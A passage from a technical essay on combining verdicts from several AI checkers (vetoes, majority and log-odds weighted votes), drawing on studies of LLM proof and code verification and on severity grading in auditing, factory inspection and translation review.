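On the full benchmark of 1,000 solutions, GPT-5-mini with the splitting method rejected 15% of the proofs labelled sound. If the 20 cases are typical, half of these rejections were right. The method would then have wrongly rejected about 8% of the proofs that really are sound, and only about 3% of sound proofs would have drawn a nonsense objection.

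Huang and colleagues go further and say that, for stronger models, the fall in accepted proofs is largely an illusion caused by the labels. Their review does not establish this. A single reading by GPT-5-mini also rejected 8.3% of the proofs labelled sound, and some of those rejections must have been right too. The effect of the labels depends on how many more hidden errors the splitting method found than a single reading did. Hidden errors would explain only about 1.4 points of the 6.7-point rise in measured false alarms if the splitting method had the same advantage on them as on labelled errors, but they would explain the entire rise if a single reading found none of them. Settling this would require reviewing the false alarms from single readings as well.

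The review also covered only rejections, so a proof with an error that both the graders and the checkers missed still counts as a correct acceptance. Some measured misses may also be wrongly labeled, because the benchmark counts a solution as sound only if it received all 7 points, while the prompt has the checkers pass solutions with minor faults. A checker that followed the prompt and passed a 6-point solution would be marked as having missed an error.

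A program can supply more reliable labels for some kinds of work. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied database queries written by language models. They counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten separate test databases. They selected the six models that wrote the best queries from 15 open models and formed all 63 possible committees of one to six members. Each committee judged 492 queries and accepted only those that every member approved.

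Small committees of strong models let fewer wrong queries through than single judges did and still passed many good ones. The results depended heavily on which models were on the committee. Every committee used the veto, so the experiment does not compare the veto with majority voting. The same six models also wrote the queries, and most of them solved almost all of the tasks. The test therefore included few wrong queries, which makes the measured catch rates imprecise.

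### More runs find more errors and more false ones

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, measured how a veto's results change as the number of runs grows. In their method, a model rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, and a further step decides which reported errors count. The researchers repeat this up to eight times, and an error flagged in any run counts. They compare this method with a model that reads the original proof several times under the same rule.

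The tests measure recall, the share of known errors that the method finds, and precision, the share of its flags that match a known error. Under a one-objection veto, another run can add flags but never remove one, so recall cannot fall as runs are added, but precision usually falls. Unlike the false-alarm rate, precision also depends on how common errors are, so a precision of 77% does not mean that 23% of sound proofs fail.

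The gains from more runs varied widely between three sets of proofs:

- On 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems, with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps. After eight runs, the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than plain reading. When a single flagged step was enough to reject the whole proof, it caught more faulty proofs, but its precision was not consistently higher.
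- On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight runs with the same model still missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. Each paper also drew several flags that matched no known error.
- On 16 proofs of research problems, with GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had reported, at a precision of 77%. More runs raised recall to 71%. Plain reading found 54% in one run, and more runs hardly helped.

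The labels for the research papers include only errors that the authors disclosed, so some unmatched flags may point to real errors. The number of unmatched flags is therefore an upper limit on the number of false ones. The referees' reports on the 16 proofs are more complete, but only three of those proofs are correct, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Extra runs of one strong model also added little on the research problems. If every run overlooks the same error, a veto cannot catch it. In this test, the modular method also used the same rewritten version of each proof in every run, which may have made the runs more alike.

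Splitting the work into small checks did not help by itself either. When GPT-5.4 mini judged each original step separately, with the whole solution in view, it objected less often. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many faulty steps as a single plain reading. The modular method also did worse than plain reading without the step that re-examines each reported error.

### When one checker sees what the others miss

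A veto can only help when the checkers disagree about a faulty item. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes AI systems that searched for a proof of an open mathematical problem. Claimed solutions went to a panel of checkers from different model families twelve times. In three of these reviews, a Gemini model approved the solution, with comments such as "mathematically rigorous", while a GPT model rejected it. If the Gemini model had been the only checker, the system would have announced a false success three times.

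Any rule that needs more than one approval would have stopped these three solutions, as the paper points out. They are therefore evidence for using a second model, but not for preferring a veto to a majority vote. No checker other than Gemini approved anything in the twelve cases, so those cases also don't show how many sound proofs the panel would have blocked.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives a better estimate of what a lone objection can add. Three models judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, or conflicted. In 27 cases, the majority gave a definite verdict although the evidence conflicted. In 13 of these, one model answered that the evidence conflicted, but the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three made the same mistake, so no voting rule could have prevented the error. A veto could therefore have prevented at most 13 of the 27 errors.

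When the judges could not say that the evidence conflicted, majority voting made the problem slightly worse on one of two datasets. The panel gave a definite verdict on 88.7% of the conflicting cases, compared with 84.0% for a single judge. There was no clear difference on the other dataset.

Repeated runs of one model have worked well on the narrower task of checking security warnings about source code. Programs that scan code for security weaknesses produce many false warnings, and in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify the real bugs. They ran the model several times on each warning and checked whether the verdicts agreed. On one of three test suites, the model also compared the reasoning from its different runs.

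On every suite, these methods flagged at least 98% of the real bugs for repair or manual attention and correctly dismissed at least 94.8% of the false warnings. If disagreement between runs sends a warning to a person, as this description suggests, one dissenting run is enough to prevent a dismissal. The researchers found that one model, o4-mini, could often reconstruct the original identity of test cases from a public suite, so they base their broader claims mainly on another suite, whose correct answers they worked out themselves and never published.

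### When a single objection blocks too much

AI-written text often contains fabricated references, and a checker can look up each reference in several databases to find them. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of this kind and found that they tend to flag a reference as soon as any one database has no record of it. With up to five lookups, the models caught 97% to 99% of the fabricated references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the real ones. A more cautious program with fixed rules caught 82% of the fabricated references and flagged 5% of the real ones.

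No database lists every publication, so a missing record is weak evidence that a reference is fake. Some programs also treat a lookup that failed for technical reasons as a missing record, which is the same problem as the missing verdicts in the student-code test. Changing the rule for combining the lookups changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 15, with the same databases and matching method.

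If 2% of references are fabricated, a rate that *HALLMARK* treats as realistic for a publication venue, then out of 1,000 references, flagging as the models do would catch about three more fabricated ones than the cautious program would. It would also flag about 400 more real ones. About one flag in 24 would be correct, compared with one in four for the cautious program.

Language models can become just as quick to object if their instructions tell them to look for errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that make small models good at finding mistakes in proofs. With the resulting prompts, the models rejected up to 37.3% of the correct proofs. Under a veto, three independent checkers with that error rate would reject about 75% of correct proofs. The researchers had to run a second search to find a combination of prompts that still caught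 errors but accepted more of the correct proofs.

Under a veto, a panel's strictest member decides most outcomes, and it may also be the panel's worst judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studied panels drawn from seven models that judged code by majority vote. Models that rejected more code tended to give verdicts that matched the truth less well. The correlation was −0.85, but with only seven models, this may not hold elsewhere. On close votes, the panels wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct code, compared with 7.5% on other votes. A narrow split in these panels was therefore weak evidence of whether the code was faulty.

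Nie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for requiring more than one objection. In their test with 16 votes on each Putnam solution, the veto's false-alarm rate was above 10%. Under a 5% limit, requiring all 16 votes to object caught 19.7% of the faulty solutions, about half as many as the best threshold. With another model on a different set of problems, the veto caught 82.9% of the faulty solutions with no false alarms, which matched the best threshold.

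### Why frequent misses favour a veto

In these results, a veto does well when checkers often miss faults and rarely invent them. Frequent misses favour the veto because a pass from a checker that misses most faults is only weak evidence against an objection. In the running example, two passes outweighed a lone objection because they came from good checkers.

In that example, the break-even cost ratio for a lone objection was 11.6 at a 10% base rate. The ratio falls to about 2.4 for checkers that catch only 25% of faults and raise false alarms on 4% of sound items, like most of those in the student-code test. It would rise to about 147 if three checkers each caught 90% of faults but raised false alarms on 37.3% of sound items.

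When checkers miss many faults, a veto is more attractive than other voting rules, but the panel still performs poorly. Three independent checkers that each catch 25% of faults still miss 42% of them under a veto.

The same reasoning works with measured rates and does not assume independence. A switch to a stricter rule is worthwhile if

L > (1 − b)/b × (rise in false-alarm rate)/(rise in catch rate)

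where L is again the harm of a missed error in false alarms and b is the base rate. The table applies this to three of the tests and to the running example, all at a base rate of 10%.

| Change of rule | Rise in false-alarm rate (points) | Rise in catch rate (points) | Worthwhile if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading to the splitting method with a veto, GPT-5-mini (Huang and colleagues) | 6.6 | about 17 | 3.6 |
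| Four objections of 14 to one (Jain and colleagues) | up to 37.5 | about 43 | about 8 at most |
| Two objections of three to one (running example) | 24.3 | 18.9 | 11.6 |
| Cautious program to a flag on any missing record (*HALLMARK*) | 38 to 43 | 15 to 17 | about 23 |

The tests differ in their tasks and in the rule that the stricter rule replaces, so the rows can't be used to rank methods. The student-code row also omits the two-objection and three-objection rules, either of which might do better than both the four-objection and one-objection rules. A team can still apply the calculation to its own records if it uses its own base rate. At the 2% rate of fabricated references, for example, the threshold in the last row rises from about 23 to about 124.

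## Weighing checkers by their reliability

Counting objections treats each one as equally good evidence, but checkers on the same panel can differ a lot in reliability. In the student-code test by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as many invalid comments as most of the other models, yet each model had one vote out of 14. A weighted vote gives more weight to more reliable checkers. A short calculation gives the best weights from the checkers' error rates, but the team has to estimate those rates first, and bad estimates can make a weighted vote worse than an equal one.

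### Log-odds weights

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, solved the simplest case. Half of the items are faulty, the two errors are equally harmful, and the checkers err independently. Checker i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the item is faulty or sound. The rule most likely to reach the right decision gives each checker the weight

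wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and follows the side with the larger total.

The fraction pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is the odds that the checker is right. A checker that is right 90% of the time objects to 90% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, so its objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 9, and its approval divides them by 9. For a checker that is right 75% of the time, the factor is 3. Factors from independent checkers multiply, so two objections from 75% checkers cancel one approval from a 90% checker. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a vote can combine the checkers' judgments if each checker's weight is the logarithm of its factor. A checker that is right half the time has a factor of 1 and therefore a weight of zero.

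Many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. For five checkers, *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) lists only seven distinct rules, ranging from following the best checker alone to taking a plain majority. For three checkers, those two are the only rules. The majority is better whenever the product of the two weaker checkers' odds of being right exceeds the best checker's odds. If the weaker two are each right 75% of the time, the best one should overrule them only if it is right more than 90% of the time. Equal weights can therefore be optimal even for a fairly unequal panel, and *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when this happens in general.

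### When the two error rates differ

Real checkers are rarely equally accurate on faulty and sound items, and passing a faulty item rarely does the same harm as rejecting a sound one. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule without assuming that the accuracies or the harms are equal. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, proved the result under slightly weaker assumptions and showed that under this rule members who share a goal have no reason to vote against their own judgement.

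In the notation used so far, checker i has catch rate dᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ. Its objection multiplies the odds of a fault by dᵢ/fᵢ, and its approval divides them by (1 − fᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ). The odds start at b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and blocking is right if they end above 1/L, where L is the harm of a missed error in false alarms. In logarithms, the team should block the item if

Σ log(dᵢ/fᵢ) over the objecting checkers − Σ log((1 − fᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ)) over the approving checkers > log((1 − b)/(bL))

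An objection and an approval from the same checker now count for different amounts. The base rate and the costs appear only on the right-hand side, so a change in either moves the threshold and leaves the weights alone. To get back to the usual form of a weighted vote, in which only objections count, give each checker the weight

wᵢ = log[dᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/(fᵢ(1 − dᵢ))]

and block when the objectors' weights add up to more than

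T = log((1 − b)/(bL)) + Σ log((1 − fᵢ)/(1 − dᵢ)) over all checkers

With identical checkers, this is the k-of-n threshold from before.

The checker that finds the most faults doesn't always get the largest weight. Gemini caught 53.5% of invalid comments but also flagged 16.2% of valid ones, so its objection multiplied the odds of a fault by 53.5/16.2, or about 3.3. An objection from a checker with a 25% catch rate and a 4% false-alarm rate, about the limits for most of the other models, multiplies the odds by 6.25. Gemini's approvals were stronger evidence, dividing the odds by 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the other checker. When objections and approvals are both counted, the formula gives Gemini slightly less weight than the other checker, even though Gemini catches about twice as many faults.

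### A panel with one strong checker

Suppose a missed error is as bad as 20 false alarms and 10% of items are faulty. Checker A catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Checkers B and C each catch 60% of faulty items and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. All three err independently.

An objection from A multiplies the odds of a fault by 18, and an approval divides them by 9.5. For B and C, the factors are 3 and 2. If B and C object while A approves, the combined factor is 3 × 3/9.5 ≈ 0.95. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they end at about 0.105, or a 9.5% chance of a fault. The other combinations work the same way:

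| Who objects | Combined factor | Chance that the item is faulty | Block if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.03 | 0.3% | 342 |
| B or C alone | 0.16 | 1.7% | 57 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| A alone | 4.5 | 33% | 2 |
| A and one of the others | 27 | 75% | 0.33 |
| All three | 162 | 95% | 0.06 |

At L = 20, the best rule blocks an item if A objects, or if B and C both do. Only A has a veto, although nobody chose to give it one in advance. The weights give the same answer. With natural logarithms, A's weight is 5.14, B and C have 1.79 each, and the threshold T is 2.84. A's weight is enough to exceed the threshold, but B's and C's must be added together to exceed it.

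A's veto is justified even though an item that only A objects to is still twice as likely to be sound as faulty. Although nine in ten items are sound, releasing a faulty one is so much worse than blocking a sound one that a team without checkers should block everything. An item therefore needs enough approval to be released, and approval from B and C isn't enough when A objects.

On the team's 1,000 items a day, the rules compare as follows:

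| Rule | Missed errors a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost in false-alarm units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A objects, or B and C both object | 6.4 | 79 | 207 |
| A decides alone | 10 | 45 | 245 |
| One-objection veto | 1.6 | 353 | 385 |
| Two objections of three | 20.8 | 50 | 466 |

The best rule that treats all three checkers equally, the one-objection veto, has almost twice the expected loss of the weighted vote. It also does worse than using A alone. If L were 5, B and C could never change the decision, so the team could drop them. At L = 100, the best weighted vote is a one-objection veto.

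### Reports with more than two grades

A checker may object because it has found an obvious error or because one step looks vaguely suspicious. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that a voter who is 99% sure and one who is 51% sure cast the same vote. In their model each member instead reports a probability, and the best rule multiplies the resulting odds. They prove that a weighted vote can always match this rule only if each member's report can lead to at most two different beliefs about the item. A checker that can only pass or object leads to two, one after a pass and one after an objection. If members may also abstain, the limit is three.

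Severity grades violate the two-belief condition. Suppose B grades its objections, reporting a critical finding on 30% of faulty items and 2% of sound ones, and an ordinary finding on 30% of faulty items and 18% of sound ones. Its overall error rates are the same as before, but a critical finding multiplies the odds of a fault by 15 and an ordinary one by 1.7. If A and C approve, a critical finding from B leaves the odds of a fault at about 0.088, high enough to block the item at L = 20. An ordinary finding leaves them at about 0.010, so the item goes through. A plain vote counts both findings the same, so it releases both items. Using the grades lowers the daily cost from 207 to 197.

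The grade matters here only as evidence that the fault is real, because every missed error still counts as equally harmful. The case for blocking would be stronger if critical faults did more harm than others. If B's critical findings multiplied the odds by less than about 8.6, one alone would not justify blocking, and using the grades would be no better than the plain vote.

A team can still decide by adding up weights if each grade has its own, in this case log 15 for a critical finding, log 1.7 for an ordinary one and −log 2 for a pass. But it must then estimate more numbers for each checker.

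### Estimating the weights

With labelled items, the team can measure how often each checker gives each kind of report on faulty items and on sound ones, and take the ratio of the two rates. This is safer than using the checker's own stated confidence, since language models' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. Adding up weights based on these ratios assumes that the checkers are independent. A logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can allow for some overlap between checkers.

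*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weights help on a related task. A language model wrote many answers to each question, and 33 other models scored them to select the best-scoring one. Unlike in a decision to block or release a single item, a checker that is too harsh on every answer does not distort the ranking. The checkers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights fitted to the correct labels beat a plain average of the scores by 7.8 points on average and 11.2 at most. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same questions.

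Fitting the weights with only 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average. That loss is much larger than the average gain from having all the labels, so these weights were probably worse than no weights.

The researchers' own method, Weaver, uses how often the checkers agree to estimate their reliability, mostly without labels. It needs a small labelled set, again about 1% of the data, to estimate the base rate and to choose cutoffs that turn scores into yes-or-no votes. Weaver also drops checkers whose votes look implausible, such as those that approve most answers to very hard questions.

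The idea behind the estimation is that independent checkers have only one reason to agree more often than chance, which is that they are both responding to the truth. If oᵢ is the share of all items to which checker i objects, Weaver's equations imply that

(share of items to which i and j both object) − oᵢoⱼ = b(1 − b)(dᵢ − fᵢ)(dⱼ − fⱼ)

Everything on the left side of the equation can be observed without labels. Three checkers give three such equations, one for each pair, with three unknown differences dᵢ − fᵢ.

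In the example, A objects to 13.5% of all items, and B and C to 24% each. By chance, A and B would both object to 3.24% of items, but they actually both object to 6.30%, an excess of 3.06 points. A and C have the same excess, while B and C have 1.44 points. Multiplying A's two excesses and dividing by the third and by b(1 − b) gives

(d − f)² for A = 0.0306 × 0.0306/(0.0144 × 0.09) = 0.7225

so d − f = 0.85, which is correct. A's catch rate is then 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.90. The calculation also assumes that the checkers are better than chance, because a panel that was consistently wrong would agree just as much. Weaver solves the equations for all pairs at once, looking for the rates that fit them best.

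Shared mistakes can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose B and C jointly object to 8% of sound items instead of 4%, perhaps because they misread the same kind of argument, while their individual error rates stay the same. The method counts the extra agreement as evidence of skill, and estimates that B and C each catch 91% of faults and A only 54%. A team that relied on these estimates would require objections from two of the three checkers and release items that only A had flagged. Its daily cost would be 499, compared with 241 if it had kept A's veto.

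Weaver nevertheless did well in its own tests. *Weaver*, a shorter account of the work by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, gives results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's first answer was right 42.9% of the time, its most frequent answer 45.5%, and the answer Weaver chose 72.1%. No selection method could have exceeded 82.8%, the share of questions for which at least one of the model's 100 answers was right. When more than 20 checkers agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split.

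Across all tasks, Weaver beat the plain average by 17.1%. Weights learned from fully labelled data gained less, so some of Weaver's improvement probably comes from dropping poor checkers and converting scores rather than from its weights.

### When equal weights are safer

At a 10% base rate, 100 labelled items contain only about ten faulty ones. A has a 35% chance of catching all ten. Its estimated catch rate is then 100%, so the formula gives its approval infinite weight, and B and C can never overrule it. The team would then let A decide alone, at a daily cost of 245 instead of 207. One remedy is to add one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss to each count, which gives an estimate of 11/12 and restores the correct rule.

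Errors in the estimates for B and C do less damage. If the other rates are right, the rule stays the same as long as both estimated catch rates are between about 41% and 87%. Below that range, B and C together can no longer block an item, and above it their approvals can overrule A's objection. A team can test its own rule by varying each rate within its plausible range and checking whether any decision changes.

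Changes in the inputs are harder to guard against because the old labels don't reveal them. Suppose the system that writes the items improves and its remaining faults are subtler, so A now catches only 60% of them. If nothing else changes, the one-objection veto becomes the better rule. The weighted rule's daily cost rises from 207 to 591, while the veto's rises only from 385 to 481 because it never relied on A's approval.

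A checker's reliability can change a lot between similar tasks. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) tested five critics, which are models trained to judge other models' reasoning, on six benchmarks of questions about images. Each critic made the results worse than no checking on at least two benchmarks. One critic, LLaVA-Critic, raised accuracy from 76.4% to 81.6% on questions about depth and distance but lowered it from 74.3% to 67.5% on the two-dimensional half of the same benchmark. A team that set this critic's weight using the depth and distance questions would trust it far too much on the two-dimensional ones.

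Sinha and colleagues also tested what happens when the wrong checker gets the most influence. Their method, VERDICT, uses three copies of one model to judge each step of an argument. One checks the step against the image, one checks its logic, and one checks its relevance. The visual checker has the most influence. On one benchmark, VERDICT reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for a plain average. When the researchers swapped the settings of the visual and relevance checkers, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The swapped settings therefore scored 1.0 point below the plain average, while the original settings scored 0.7 points above it.

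Equal weights are safer when the checkers are about equally good, when the team has only a few labelled faults, or when inputs change faster than the team can label new ones. They are a poor choice when one checker is clearly better than the rest, as A is in the example. A compromise is to drop the weakest checkers and give the others equal votes. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, this gained 3.6 points on average, though they used the correct labels to choose which checkers to keep.

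Berend and colleagues prove that majority votes among the best one, three, five or more checkers can rank in any order, so a team that finds three worse than one can't conclude that five will be worse too. Another compromise is to give the best checker several votes and everyone else one. Performance then has a single peak as the best checker's votes increase, so the team can add votes until results get worse. Both results assume that the two types of error are equally harmful and equally likely.

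### Averages that cancel an objection

Many systems average the checkers' scores instead of counting votes, which lets several mild approvals cancel one serious objection. For example, if six checkers give scores from 0 to 1 and an item needs an average of 0.6, an item that one checker scores at zero still passes as long as the other five average at least 0.72.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared an average of this kind with a veto. Six AI modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six proposed protocols that let computers reach agreement even if some of them malfunction. Each module had its own concern, such as proofs, efficiency or simplicity. Under a one-objection veto, the panel accepted none of the six proposals. With an average score and a threshold of 0.6, it accepted all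 six. (The study calls this a weighted rule, but every module's score counted equally.)

The modules then designed a compromise. A module could still block a proposal, but only by naming a specific, checkable technical problem. The block lasted until the module withdrew its objection or accepted a rebuttal. A proposal also needed enough support and could not leave any one module too dissatisfied. Two proposals passed under this rule, and three passed with adjusted settings.

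These numbers show how much the choice of rule can change the outcome, but not which rule is best. All six proposals had already passed the study's basic requirements, so the study had no known faulty proposals for a rule to miss. A rule that accepted every proposal without review would have matched the average. The researchers also ran each rule only once.

An average also doesn't show whether the checkers agreed. Sinha and colleagues compare a step scored (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) with one scored (0.9, 0.3, 0.9). Both average 0.7, but VERDICT accepts the first and rejects the second. It moves each checker's score part of the way towards the others, then requires an average above 0.6 and an average distance from the mean below 0.1. The second set of scores becomes about (0.80, 0.55, 0.77), with an average distance from the mean of 0.11, so the step narrowly fails.

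VERDICT averaged 70.2% accuracy over the six benchmarks, compared with 66.3% without checking and 68.7% for a plain average of the scores. Ranking steps by their lowest score, the closest equivalent to a veto, reached 66.9%. Rejecting steps with high-variance scores also did worse than the plain average, at 67.7%. Using disagreement therefore helped only after VERDICT's adjustment, and the benefit was small. On one benchmark, changing the minimum average score moved VERDICT's accuracy by almost ten points, far more than its lead over the plain average.

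Weighted-voting theory doesn't automatically favour rejecting the split step either. Suppose the scores were independent, accurate probabilities that a step is valid, and valid and invalid steps were equally common. The odds that a step is valid would then be about 13 to 1 if its scores were (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and 35 to 1 if they were (0.9, 0.3, 0.9), so the split step would be safer to accept.

The case for rejecting it is that the three checkers look for different faults. A visual checker that misses gaps in logic is about as likely to approve a step with a gap as one without, so its approval should barely change the odds of a logical fault, however reliable it is on images. Likewise, a high efficiency score for a protocol proposal is no evidence that its proof is complete. An average counts such approvals in full against the objection of the one checker that looked for the fault.

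## How auditors and inspectors grade faults by severity

Auditors, factory inspectors and translation reviewers have long turned lists of graded faults into a single pass or fail, usually in one of two ways. A *weighted sum* gives each fault a weight and fails the item if the total is too high. A *class limit* caps the number of faults in one severity class, often at zero for the worst class, and an item that exceeds the cap fails however well it does elsewhere. A weighted sum counts only faults, so approvals cannot cancel them as they can in an average. But an item with one very serious fault can still pass a weighted sum if it has few other faults.

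### Material weaknesses in an audit

A company's internal controls are the routines that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as a second signature on large payments. In the United States, auditors who examine these controls follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. They sort flaws in the controls into three grades:

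| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control is missing, badly designed or badly carried out, so staff may not prevent or detect misstatements in time | Inform management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Also inform the audit committee in writing |
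| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement, one large enough to matter to investors, will get through | Also give an adverse opinion on the controls |

Auditors grade a flaw in a company's controls by how likely the controls are to let a misstatement through and how large that misstatement could be. To judge the size, they look at the amounts and the volume of transactions exposed to the flaw. They don't have to express the likelihood as a percentage. A company with correct accounts can still have a material weakness, because no misstatement needs to have occurred.

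This likelihood concerns what a real flaw could lead to, not whether the auditor is right about the flaw.

Under the PCAOB's definitions, one material weakness rules out a favourable opinion on a company's controls, however good the rest of them are. Effective controls give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. Controls with a material weakness cannot give that assurance, because the weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error goes unnoticed.

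An auditor grades a flaw as less severe if a compensating control is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. For example, if nobody approves large payments in advance, a monthly check of each payment against its invoice might lower the grade, but excellent payroll controls would not.

Several lesser deficiencies can also combine into a material weakness. Auditors must consider together any deficiencies that affect the same significant account, the same assertion about it or the same component of the control system. Suppose two independent controls each catch 95% of large errors in an account. If one stops working, 5% of the errors get through, and if both stop, all of them do. Adding the separate effects of the two failures would predict only about 10%, so a weighted sum of deficiencies would understate the risk when controls back each other up.

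Auditors are not required to search for flaws that are less severe than a material weakness, even in combination, so they are not allowed to report that they found none. Similarly, if a team tells its AI checkers to look only for critical faults, a clean report is not evidence that there are no ordinary ones.

### How often companies report a weakness before a restatement

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to report on their internal controls. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that later restated (corrected) their published accounts. All had control weaknesses at the time of the original error, but only 32.4% reported a material weakness in that period. The others and their auditors reported effective controls. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

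The rule therefore gave early warning in about one third of the cases in this sample. Its strictness made no difference in the others because nobody had reported a top-grade fault.

Auditors and managers may have missed these weaknesses, or found them and chosen a lower grade. Rice and Weber found signs that incentives affect reporting. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditors large fees for other services. They were more likely to report one after a recent change of auditor or management, or if the auditor had put in more effort. These patterns don't prove that anyone knowingly avoided the top grade, since a large company's weaknesses may be harder to find.

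The sample also leaves out companies that reported a weakness and fixed it before it led to a restatement. The catch rate across all companies could therefore be higher, and the study cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 (about 20%) had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). This share may not be comparable with the earlier 32.4%, which counts only companies with identifiable weaknesses.

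The later study also found that restating companies were more likely to face penalties if they had reported weaknesses, according to the American Accounting Association's account of the work. The researchers suggest that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can no longer plausibly claim to have been unaware of it. Companies with worse problems may also be more likely both to report them and to face penalties. Either way, the people who assign the most severe grade have a reason to avoid it, and a stricter rule for that grade gives them a stronger one.

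### Separate limits for classes of defects

Factory inspectors usually judge a large batch from a random sample. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) divides defects into three classes. A critical defect is likely to endanger people or stop a major system, such as a ship or aircraft, from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable. A minor defect has little effect on use.

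Each class can have its own acceptable quality level, the highest average rate of defects that still counts as satisfactory. Inspectors use this level and the lot size to look up how many units to sample and how many defects to accept. For example, *MIL-V-62475(AT)*, a specification for a military vehicle, sets the level for a group of minor defects at 150 per 100 units, an average of 1.5 per vehicle.

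Inspectors switch to stricter sampling if they reject two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. The Department of Defense applies these rules to each class of defect separately, so a supplier whose lots keep failing for scratches gets stricter inspection for minor defects only.

When inspectors count defective units instead of defects, they classify each unit by its worst defect. A kettle with three scratches counts as one minor defective, and no number of further scratches would make it a major one.

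The current international standard developed from the military standard (Vandenbemden, 2026). Its new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps the separate classes of fault and has a special clause for critical faults.

A limit of zero applies only to the sample drawn from a lot. If 1% of the kettles in a large lot are dangerous, a random sample of 125 has a 28% chance of containing none of them. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes a sample of 299. The Department of Defense warns that its plans are unsuitable where the acceptable rate is a few defects per million.

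### One lot under both rules

Dodge and Torrey's demerit plan of 1956 uses a weighted sum. The plan assigns each defect demerits according to its class, and the total measures the product's quality.

Suppose an inspector tests 125 kettles from one lot. A critical defect could give someone an electric shock, a major one stops the kettle from boiling, and a minor one is a scratch. Under the class limits, the lot passes with no critical defects, at most 5 major ones and at most 10 minor ones. Under the demerit rule, a critical defect counts 25, a major one 5 and a minor one 1, and the lot passes with a total of at most 30. (These limits and weights are only illustrative.)

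The inspector finds 4 major and 8 minor defects, and the lot passes under both rules. The table also shows three other results that the same inspection could have had:

| Result | Critical | Major | Minor | Demerits | Class limits | Demerit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual findings | 0 | 4 | 8 | 28 | pass | pass |
| One more major and one more minor defect | 0 | 5 | 9 | 34 | pass | fail |
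| Only scratches | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | fail | pass |
| One shock risk and three scratches | 1 | 0 | 3 | 28 | fail | pass |

The lot with 5 major and 9 minor defects is poor in both respects, but it passes because the class limits apply to each count separately. When a lot has only scratches, the demerit rule lets them use up the allowance that major defects would have taken. In the last row, the rule lets a kettle that could electrocute someone use that allowance too.

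Raising the weight of a critical defect above 30 would solve this last problem, because one critical defect would then fail the lot by itself. A team can therefore set the weights in a sum so that any critical finding triggers a failure, just as it can give a checker a veto by assigning that checker a large enough weight.

No choice of weights can reproduce the separate limits for major and minor defects. Six major defects must fail the lot, and so must eleven minor ones, so each major defect must weigh more than a sixth of the total allowed and each minor defect more than an eleventh. A lot with five major and ten minor defects would then exceed the total by at least 74%, yet it would pass under the separate limits. The team has to decide whether an item this close to both limits should pass.

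### Error weights in translation

Translation reviewers have a widely used scheme for weighting faults, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer marks each error in a text and gives it a type, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the usual four severity levels:

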